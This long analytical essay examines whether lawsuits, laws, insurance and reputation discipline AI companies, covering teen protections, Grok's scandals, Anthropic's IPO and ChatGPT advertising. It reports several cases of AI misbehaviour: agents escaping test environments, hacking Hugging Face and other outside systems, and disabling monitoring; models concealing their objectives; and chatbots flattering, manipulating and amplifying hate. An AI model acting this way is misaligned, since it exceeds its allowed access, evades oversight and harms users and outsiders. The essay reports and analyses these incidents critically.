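| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors | A federal inquiry and more family suits in September, a new California law on 13 October and a Senate bill on 28 October |
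| January 2026 | Meta suspends teenagers' access to AI characters | New Mexico's trial was weeks away |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Florida had sued in June |

Meta deleted its rules before the public or any official had seen them, so pressure from the press clearly came first. Deleting a few embarrassing passages also cost Meta almost nothing. For OpenAI's parental controls, the suit came before the federal inquiry and the Senate hearing that September. But the suit was front-page news, so the dates don't show whether OpenAI acted more from fear of damages or of bad publicity. OpenAI's safety team had also presented plans in June to protect vulnerable users, so the suit may only have sped up work already under way.

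Character.AI's ban is harder to explain because the company faced so many pressures within two months. The Senate bill to bar companion chatbots for minors came only a day before the decision, too late to have prompted it by itself, and Conway's ruling came five months before. The new suits and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, which also covered Meta and OpenAI, fit the timing better, and the company itself mentioned regulators. Both companies that cut teenagers off from companion characters did so after months of official scrutiny, whereas companies often changed wording and filters within days of a suit or news report.

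None of these changes followed a visible loss of customers. They were aimed mostly at minors and people in crisis, the groups whose harm can lead to large damage awards and public outrage. The changes do little for an adult whom a chatbot flatters into a bad decision or keeps talking for another hour.

### Laws on companion chatbots and manipulation

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and to have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 100,000 users each sued successfully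 over one violation, the company would owe at least $100 million.

An earlier draft targeted the business model more directly by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. The law that passed relies heavily on reminders, but the experiments on goodbyes suggest that knowing a companion is a machine gives users little protection.

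The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws that bans manipulation by name. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

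Under the Act, the company need not have intended the harm, and the harm can build up over time. Both points matter for a chatbot that learned to flatter from users' ratings. But the word "purposefully" leaves room to dispute whether anyone chose the technique, and the requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. A hint that keeps someone on a companion app for an extra 80 seconds would almost certainly be lawful unless regulators could show serious harm from months of such hints.

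The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That would be $1.4 billion for OpenAI, based on revenue of $20 billion, and about $14 billion for Meta, whose 2025 revenue was about $200 billion. For small companies, the maximum is whichever amount is lower. If Character.AI counted as small, its maximum would have been only about $4.5 million, even if it had earned its best monthly revenue all year.

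No authority appears to have fined a chatbot company under the manipulation ban by early December 2026. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and several governments appointed them late. The closest European precedent is a €5 million fine under a different law, which Italy's data protection authority imposed in 2025 on the maker of the companion app Replika, partly because it had no effective way to keep children out. So far, chatbot companies have had little reason to expect a fine of 7% of turnover.

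### What insurers will cover

Insurance could turn a rare, uncertain penalty into a regular cost. If an insurer thought a companion app had a 5% chance each year of facing $100 million in claims, it would charge the company more than $5 million a year. It would lower the price if the company removed the features most likely to cause harm. Managers would then see the cost of a risky design in every budget, years before any lawsuit.

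The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies. AIG said it did not yet plan to use its exclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Insurers have little past data on such claims, and one model can harm thousands of customers at once, which makes the losses hard to spread.

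Even the largest AI companies have struggled to buy enough insurance. In October 2025 the same newspaper reported that OpenAI was insured for up to $300 million against new AI risks, though one source put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of what Meta owes in New Mexico alone. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay future claims.

Errors are easier to insure. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements about bereavement fares, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". A business can therefore expect to pay for its chatbot's false promises, and an insurer can estimate how often they occur. Armilla, a start-up that sells such cover through the Lloyd's insurance market in London, compares an AI system's performance with its level when the policy began.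 A fall in accuracy from 95% to 85%, for example, might lead to a payout. A companion chatbot that became steadily better at keeping teenagers talking would show no such fall, so this test would not lead to a payout.

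## Grok's scandals, the 2026 break-ins, and whether customers and investors left

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers many of its users publicly on Musk's social network X, so anyone can see its failures and know whom to blame. By contrast, families often learned what a chatbot had told a teenager only after a death. Grok caused worldwide scandals in July 2025 and January 2026. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to admit that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. All of these failures were public, so they can be used to test whether customers and investors leave once they find out.

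### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from an update the previous weekend, with an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction the same day. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced the next morning that she was stepping down, without saying whether the posts were the reason.

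According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI apologised that Friday and blamed outdated code that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The company also said that old instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep its reply engaging had led Grok to reinforce hateful views already in a thread. If so, the scandal was partly an extreme, public case of sycophancy.

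More customers seem to have arrived than left. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. TechCrunch reported that month, using data from the tracking firm Appfigures, that Grok's daily income from iPhone and iPad users rose from $99,000 the day before the release to $419,000 two days after it. The new model probably caused the jump, and the scandal could still have cost xAI some revenue. The figures would look much the same if the posts had put off one in ten potential subscribers.

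The American government hesitated only briefly to buy from xAI. On 14 July the Department of Defense announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, left xAI out of a set of AI deals in August, and *Wired* reported that some GSA staff believed the posts were the reason. By late September the GSA had signed a deal with xAI at 42 cents per agency for 18 months, a price so low that the delay cost xAI almost nothing directly.

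### The sexualised images of January 2026

In late 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Many users wanted this feature, unlike the antisemitic posts. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes realistic images of women and children spreading across X without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

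X changed the feature twice within a week, while governments were stepping up their pressure:

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demands an explanation from X |
| 6 | xAI announces that it has raised $20 billion from investors |
| 9 | X limits Grok's image tool to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
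| 15 | Ofcom notes X's statement that it has stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people |

The first change kept the tool available to paying customers. The British prime minister's office said this turned "the creation of unlawful images into a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. Charging may make offenders easier to identify, but it also gives people who want such images a reason to subscribe. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) described the two countries' bans as the first in the world. X announced the stricter change only after those bans and after Ofcom had opened its investigation (Ofcom, 2026). This order suggests that governments had more influence than customers.

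A national ban takes customers away even if they don't mind what the company did. But Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) described these bans as temporary, and both countries had lifted them by early February. The investigations could cost more. Ireland's online safety regulator was discussing Grok with the European Commission in early January, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026), and the Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January. British law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. The maximum fine would reach $2 billion, a tenth of what xAI had just raised, only if the company's annual revenue were $20 billion, many times what X earned.

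Investors had probably committed most of the $20 billion before the images became a major story, which makes it weaker evidence that they were indifferent to the scandal. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, then bought xAI in February, so outsiders could no longer see what xAI alone was worth. Government demand is easier to see. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would use Grok on its networks.

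Most victims of Grok's image scandal were people in photographs who had no subscription to cancel. Studies of earlier corporate misconduct found little or no reputational penalty when a company harmed outsiders, and the scandal fits that pattern.

### Lawsuits and inquiries after the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during tests.

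California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and described it as one of 80 known incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

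Like the suits over teenagers, this suit alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about safety, but it also uses a different legal theory. Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", meaning that its conduct endangers the public at large (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This theory fits cases where outsiders are harmed, because the state doesn't have to find an injured customer.

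Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the current ones. Taking back profits removes the gain from a risky practice but adds no punishment, so a company with some chance of never being caught would still profit from it on average. The profits are also hard to identify here because nobody paid OpenAI to hack Hugging Face. A court would have to estimate how much the company saved by testing with weaker safeguards, or how much sooner it could sell its models.

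The European Union has moved more slowly. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. But some lawyers argue that the law exempts this kind of testing as research.

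### What business customers objected to

Anthropic offers better evidence on whether customers left, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third, when Anthropic disclosed the incidents. Revenue therefore grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second.

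The slowdown could reflect lost trust, but other explanations are at least as plausible. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes it to unpopular Claude models, a strong model from OpenAI, customers' objections to how Anthropic retained their data, and perhaps the season. Even a fairly large loss of sales would be impossible to detect from the total. If the incidents had cost Anthropic 5% of its sales that quarter, or almost $900 million, growth without them would have been 54% instead of 47%.

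The customer figures hide departures in the same way. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September. This measure normally compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. Retention would be 900% if every customer spent nine times as much as before, but also if customers who had provided a tenth of the earlier revenue left and the rest spent ten times as much.

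Some customers complained about Anthropic's precautions. The company wanted to monitor how customers used its most capable models so that it could detect misuse, but many businesses wanted it to store none of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise, developed with more than 100 customers, that would keep the data in computer systems the customer controls. Until this was ready, eligible customers could use the models without Anthropic storing their data.

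Anthropic also made its safeguards less intrusive. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic's new models would intervene 85% less often in medical and biology questions, and about 60% less often in some users' cybersecurity work. Fewer interventions can mean fewer mistakes, since a doctor asking about a virus is usually no threat. Still, Anthropic was promising customers fewer restrictions weeks after the break-ins, while OpenAI was limiting the release of its newest model.

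### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in the section on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Such warnings are unusual, since companies said almost nothing about harm to society in most of the annual reports researchers have studied.

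Several of Anthropic's warnings to investors bear directly on incidents like the break-ins. It said increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, which could make it harder to measure whether they behave as intended. It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

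Readers disagreed about how frank the warnings were. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger, because it mentioned the risk to humanity only briefly and treated most problems with its models' behaviour as ordinary engineering. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company said little about risks to everyone else. Risk sections are meant to inform investors, so this objection is partly to the format itself. A long list of warnings also protects a company in court, since shareholders who lose money will find it harder to argue that it misled them.

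The most specific reputational warning Nolan describes concerns Anthropic's dispute with the US government over limits on the use of its models. In February President Donald Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to agree to every lawful military use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a national security risk, which the company is fighting in court. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, because customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

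The same government that brought Grok into the Pentagon during the scandal over Grok's images stopped buying from a company that had placed limits on its product. Both decisions involved politics as well as purchasing, and they are weak evidence about ordinary businesses. But they show that a large customer can punish a company for restraint, which the simple theory of reputation leaves out.

### A larger sale at a higher price

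The share sale took place on 19 November, ten weeks after Anthropic disclosed its fourth break-in. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the sale raised more than $81 billion, a record for a first public share sale, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic raised both the price and the number of shares in the final two days before its IPO. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, lists a planned offer of 825 million shares at $70 to $78, or about $61 billion at the midpoint. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a final offer of 980 million shares at $83, about a third more money. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day.

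Buyers almost certainly knew about the bad news. California had sued OpenAI over the same kind of incident three days before the sale. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes a statement that scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published the day before the sale, which accused Anthropic of developing AI recklessly while branding itself as safe. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed it within a week.

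Investors had unusual power at that moment because Anthropic had agreed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and needed their money. They have much less say after the sale, since the founders and a trust that elects most of the board control the company, and shareholders who disapprove can do little except sell.

The incidents may still have cost Anthropic money, despite the high price. If investors saw a 10% chance that a future incident would destroy a fifth of the company's value, they would have paid 2% less for it. Nobody could detect that $30 billion discount in a price that had just risen well above its planned range. Buyers in a share sale are also the investors least worried about the company, and the most worried may never have placed an order.

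Later share prices are too volatile to be useful evidence. *Fortune* reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week and were about 45% above that price by 4 December. For a company of Anthropic's size, a 45% rise would be worth more than $600 billion.

### Why the scandals may have cost so little

Rapid growth explains much of this. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times its level a year earlier, and Grok's income jumped when xAI released a better model the day after the antisemitic posts. In both cases, new demand could offset sales lost through a substantial drop in trust. If growth is the main reason, a similar scandal should visibly hurt a company whose sales are flat.

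The victims were mostly outsiders, which explains customers' response to Grok's image scandal better than their response to the break-ins. A subscriber who asks Grok for a picture gets the same product whether or not Grok's images harm strangers. But a business that lets an AI agent into its computer systems has good reason to worry when similar agents exceed their limits elsewhere. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst, Rolfes, listed damage to businesses' trust, legal liability and slower sales of new products among the ways such failures could hurt investors. Renewal records could show whether customers who give agents access to their systems cut spending more than customers who only ask a chatbot questions.

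Whether customers lacked alternatives is harder to assess. Business customers could leave, and in June Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) had quoted one chief executive who called the risk of them switching to cheaper models "existential". But a customer who left OpenAI for Anthropic because of the Hugging Face attack would soon have learned that Claude had broken into systems too.

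Daily usage records from late July could help show whether customers cared about the break-ins. OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July and Anthropic announced its first three on 30 July, so for nine days Anthropic looked like the safer choice. Companies that pay by use can move work between models quickly. If the records show customers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic in those nine days and stopping afterwards, many of them cared about the break-ins but had no better alternative after 30 July. If usage hardly changed, they probably didn't care much, or couldn't move that fast.

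Anthropic's openness may have reassured some investors. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no further case as severe as the four. A buyer might conclude that few bad surprises remained. Earlier research found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company has already disclosed the risk.

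OpenAI's experience, however, shows that a company's openness can be used against it. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosures, including one that its agents had been able to disable monitoring. If openness brings lawsuits and little extra trust, other companies may decide to search less thoroughly for problems. The British government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with a Claude model, which Anthropic had not included in its four. Comparing how customers reacted to that report and to Anthropic's own announcements would help show whether they reward a company for speaking first, although one comparison could not settle the question.

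Anthropic had no public share price when it disclosed the break-ins, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, may be a partial substitute. Mowshowitz says their prices implied a fall of about 4% in Anthropic's value on the news of its third-quarter revenue. If enough people were already trading in such markets on 30 July and 9 September, an event study could estimate how much each disclosure changed traders' estimates of the company's value.

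## Advertising in ChatGPT and Claude's promise to carry none

The leading AI companies kept growing through the scandals of 2025 and 2026, but a company might still win customers by promising to treat them better than its rivals do. Anthropic tried this in February 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would carry adverts. It promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of them and publicised the promise with Super Bowl commercials. The promise cost Anthropic little revenue, because it earns most of its money from businesses. The promise is also easy to check, because anyone can see an advert, but users will find it much harder to tell whether a chatbot's advice serves them or the company.

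### What an extra hour of chat earns

Suppose a chatbot keeps a user talking for an hour longer than they needed. It writes 30 replies in that time, which cost the company 6 cents in computing power. The company's income from the hour depends on what it charges for. An advertiser might pay 2 cents each time the user sees an advert, with one advert for every five replies. A subscriber pays $20 a month however much they chat. A business might pay half a cent per reply, or a fixed fee for each finished task. With these invented prices, the extra hour has the following effect on profit:

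| What the company charges for | Income | Computing cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts seen | 12 cents | 6 cents | +6 cents |
| Flat subscription | 0 | 6 cents | −6 cents |
| Business use, per reply | 15 cents | 6 cents | +9 cents |
| Business use, per finished task | 0 | 6 cents | −6 cents |

The subscription company loses 6 cents on the hour, but if each renewal brings $12 of profit, it recovers the loss once the hour raises the user's chance of renewing by half a percentage point. So a company without adverts can still gain from flattery or a clingy goodbye, but it has no reason to prefer a long flattering conversation to a short one that leaves the user equally keen to renew.

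A business that pays by the reply has good reason to look for a quicker chatbot, because it also pays the employee who is chatting. At $40 an hour, the wasted wages cost it more than 250 times as much as the chatbot. This limits what seems to be the worst incentive, since charging a business by the reply brings in the most money. AI companies compete on efficiency. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 had made each task 40% cheaper for customers than its predecessor, Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). When a person chats at home, nobody tracks the cost of the wasted time.

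Advertising doesn't always reward long conversations either. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most advertising campaigns in ChatGPT now pay for clicks or aim for results such as sales. If a click is worth $3, it earns as much as 150 views at 2 cents each. A two-minute conversation about mattresses could then earn $3, while an hour-long conversation about a quarrel with a sister may earn nothing. A company paid this way has less reason to prolong conversations and more reason to turn them towards shopping.

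### OpenAI's adverts and Anthropic's pledge

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would first test adverts on American adults who used ChatGPT for free or paid for Go, a new $8-a-month plan (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). Its more expensive plans would stay free of adverts. Clearly labelled adverts would appear below ChatGPT's answers when a product was relevant to the conversation.

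OpenAI also promised that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see users' conversations, and that it would never sell users' data to advertisers. Users could turn off personalised adverts and would always have a way to avoid adverts altogether, including a paid plan. The company wrote that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". During the test, it would show no adverts to anyone it knew or predicted to be under 18, and none near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

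Anthropic published its pledge, *Claude is a space to think*, on 4 February. The company ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users had not asked for. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without adverts would look for the cause, such as stress or habits, while one with adverts would also have to consider whether it could sell something.

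OpenAI's promises partly cover this example, since the company had said it would keep adverts away from health topics in its test, and sleep problems arguably count as health. The same temptation could arise when someone asks whether to repair an old laptop or replace it. Anthropic also argued that even adverts outside the answers would give a company a reason to maximise how long people stay and how often they return. It added that such incentives tend to grow once a company has built revenue targets around them.

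The commercials were less measured. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* lists their titles as "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation", and their slogan as "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In one, a man asks a chatbot, played by an actor, how to communicate better with his mother, and it recommends a dating site for meeting older women. Forrester pointed out that Microsoft had already put adverts in its chatbot, Copilot.

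Sam Altman replied on X the same day, calling the campaign "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI had promised not to put adverts into answers in this way. He said users would reject a chatbot that did, which is the reputation argument. He also said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wanted to reach billions who could not pay for a subscription.

Altman was right that the commercials showed something OpenAI had ruled out. Anthropic's written argument was more careful, because it was about where advertising incentives might lead. Altman's point about access also has some merit, since a chatbot that only paying customers can use may treat them well but do nothing for everyone else.

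### How the promises have held up

Neither company appears to have broken its promises by early December 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) found no adverts or sponsored answers among the products in Anthropic's prospectus. In November, after Anthropic went public, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that the company still ruled out adverts in Claude, but that its large spending commitments could test that position.

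OpenAI repeated most of its promises on 31 August, when its adverts had reached more than 40 countries. It did not repeat the sentence about time spent, though it said that its January principles still guided the business. In January, OpenAI had planned to choose adverts based on the current conversation. By August, it could also use the user's wider activity in ChatGPT, depending on the country and the user's settings. This change is consistent with the January promises, which already allowed personalised adverts, but it makes each user more valuable to advertisers.

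OpenAI also said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. A native advert is one that resembles the material around it, such as a sponsored article in a newspaper. OpenAI could still label such adverts clearly, but users would have to look harder to tell them from ChatGPT's own advice.

OpenAI says that the adverts have not damaged trust. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported in March that there was "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few users dismissed the adverts. In August, OpenAI said that its measures of trust had remained strong, but it gave no figures and did not explain what it measured. If the company treats continued use as a sign of trust, it would miss people who no longer believe ChatGPT's recommendations but still use it for other tasks, such as homework.

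### What the adverts earn

OpenAI's advertising income was running at $1 billion a year in August. In early December, its finance chief said the rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a day of heavy online shopping at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026) reported her warning that the $3 billion was a projection from that one day. OpenAI therefore took in roughly $8 million from adverts on Cyber Monday, compared with about $5.5 million on a typical day earlier in the month.

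The $2 billion figure is therefore the better guide. It is about 4% of OpenAI's total revenue, which was roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so adverts bring in about $2 per user a year, compared with $240 from a subscriber who pays $20 a month.

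A scandal over biased answers would cancel out everything OpenAI currently earns from adverts if it cost the company just over 4% of its other income. Keeping its promises is therefore in the company's own interest for now, provided that users would find out if it broke them.

That balance could shift. Advertising revenue doubled in less than three months, while OpenAI's total revenue was flat for two months and came in about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Managers who miss their targets are likely to seek more revenue from adverts. They could show more adverts without breaking any promise, or choose between two versions of ChatGPT partly by which one leads to more purchases. Choosing a version that way would influence ChatGPT's answers even if no advertiser had paid for a recommendation.

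Anthropic gives up very little by comparison. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80%. If Claude had 100 million weekly users and adverts earned $2 a year from each, Anthropic would make $200 million a year from them, or about 0.3% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate. The promise is easy to keep because it costs so little, so it doesn't show how Anthropic would treat its users if a lot of money were at stake.

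### Users who switched

If restraint can win customers, Claude should have gained users when Anthropic looked more trustworthy than OpenAI, as it did twice in February 2026.

After the Super Bowl, CNBC reported an analysis by the bank BNP Paribas in which Claude's daily users rose by 11% and ChatGPT's by 2.7%. Claude started from a much smaller number, however. If ChatGPT had 20 times as many daily users, its 2.7% rise would be about five times as many people as Claude's 11%. OpenAI also ran a commercial during the game. The figures therefore suggest that both companies gained from the publicity, not that users left ChatGPT to escape its adverts.

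The second case involved trust more directly. At the end of February, after the government had turned against Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its models, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. TechCrunch, citing data from the tracking firm Sensor Tower, reported that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as the day before. That weekend, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

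These are large changes in small numbers. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. Deleting the app doesn't close the account, and the person may reinstall it a week later or keep using the website. A download is even weaker evidence of a lasting switch, since it is free and many people never open the app again.

Later figures show no lasting damage to ChatGPT. It passed 1 billion weekly users by August, and Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reported that it had more than 100 million paying users by 2 December. Anthropic told TechCrunch in March that paid Claude subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year. But it had also released popular programming and office tools in that period, so politics explains only part of the increase. In June, Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, still called Claude "just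 not competitive as a consumer AI platform", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

Losing a million users would be hard to see in a total of a billion. Anthropic could measure lasting switching much better by tracking the people who first subscribed that weekend. If they were as likely to still be paying six months later as people who joined in an ordinary week, trust had won Anthropic lasting customers, but if most had left by April, their subscriptions were a protest.

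Customers can switch quickly when they dislike a product. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2, which many early testers criticised, took 5.9% of spending through programming interfaces, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release. Part of this gap arose because OpenAI undercharged for GPT-6.2 until it fixed a billing error on 25 November. Even so, developers who can switch models within hours seem to do so when another model is better, but there is no comparable sign that they switch because of a company's principles.

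The courts have not settled whether the government's measures against Anthropic were lawful. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

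### What would make a pledge believable

Anthropic's pledge is a statement on its website. The company left room to change its policy, promising to be transparent about its reasons if it ever needed to "revisit this approach". A company that secretly broke such a pledge could face a claim for deception, but it would not be deceiving anyone if it announced the change first.

Since the founders and the trust control Anthropic, outside shareholders can't force the company to sell adverts, which makes the pledge more credible, but they can't stop it from selling them either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' interests against those of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under that duty, the company could easily argue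 for an advert-supported Claude that more people could afford.

Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials probably do more to hold it to its promise of no adverts in Claude than its legal structure does. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the commercials are spending that loses its value if the company cheats. Users would see an advert in Claude within minutes, and a rival could respond by replaying Anthropic's own commercials.

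Anthropic could go further by agreeing in a contract to refund a year's fees, $240, to every subscriber who saw an advert in Claude. If it had 10 million subscribers and adverts earned $2 per user a year, breaking the promise would cost $2.4 billion and bring in $20 million a year. Such a promise would be easy to believe, and it would cost nothing to a company that meant to keep it. It would do little for free users, who have no fees to get back.

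The pledge also did not rule out taking commissions. Anthropic hopes that Claude will make purchases and bookings for its users, and it promised that users, not advertisers, would initiate them. But a company that earned 3% of every hotel booking would have some reason to prefer expensive hotels, even if it carried no adverts.

To check OpenAI's promise that adverts don't influence answers, an outside tester could ask the same questions through free accounts with adverts and paid accounts without them, using the same model, and count how often each recommends buying something. If the true rates were 22% and 20%, about 6,500 answers from each kind of account would give the tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A university department could afford that. But if OpenAI had changed the model to recommend purchases more often to everyone, this test wouldn't detect it. That would require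 an auditor with access to the company's own experiments, who could see whether income from adverts had helped decide which version to release.

Public tests of manipulative behaviour already exist. In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues gave 660 prompts to 14 language models and checked the replies for dark patterns, such as favouring the developer's own products or posing as a friend to keep the user coming back. On average, 48% of replies contained one. Claude models had some of the lowest rates, although one of the three models that judged the replies was also a Claude model.

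The companies have since replaced all of those models, so the results are weak evidence about today's products. Such a test would be more useful if someone ran it on every major release and published the results by company. Even then, companies could train a model to do well on a known test, and single prompts can't detect flattery that builds up over months.

### One reputation for the whole industry

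When people blame "AI" for what one company did, its competitors lose business too. Suppose there are ten chatbot companies of equal size, and one could spend $30 million on precautions to prevent a scandal that would cost $100 million in lost business. If customers would blame only that company, the precautions are worth the money. If they would blame AI in general and leave all ten companies equally, the company responsible would lose only $10 million, so it is $20 million better off without the precautions. The other nine would lose $90 million between them, however careful they were.

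Anthropic described this danger to investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and harm Anthropic even if its own models were not involved. Public hostility to AI may already be a problem for the company. In August, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* cited a CNBC report that the prospectus would treat this hostility as a key risk.

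Careful companies can respond by supporting rules that bind everyone, which would stop competitors from damaging the reputation they all share. They can also try to distinguish themselves from the rest of the industry, as Anthropic did with its slogan. This is easier with adverts than with most other faults, because users can see which chatbots carry them. It is much harder with security, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had to admit to break-ins.

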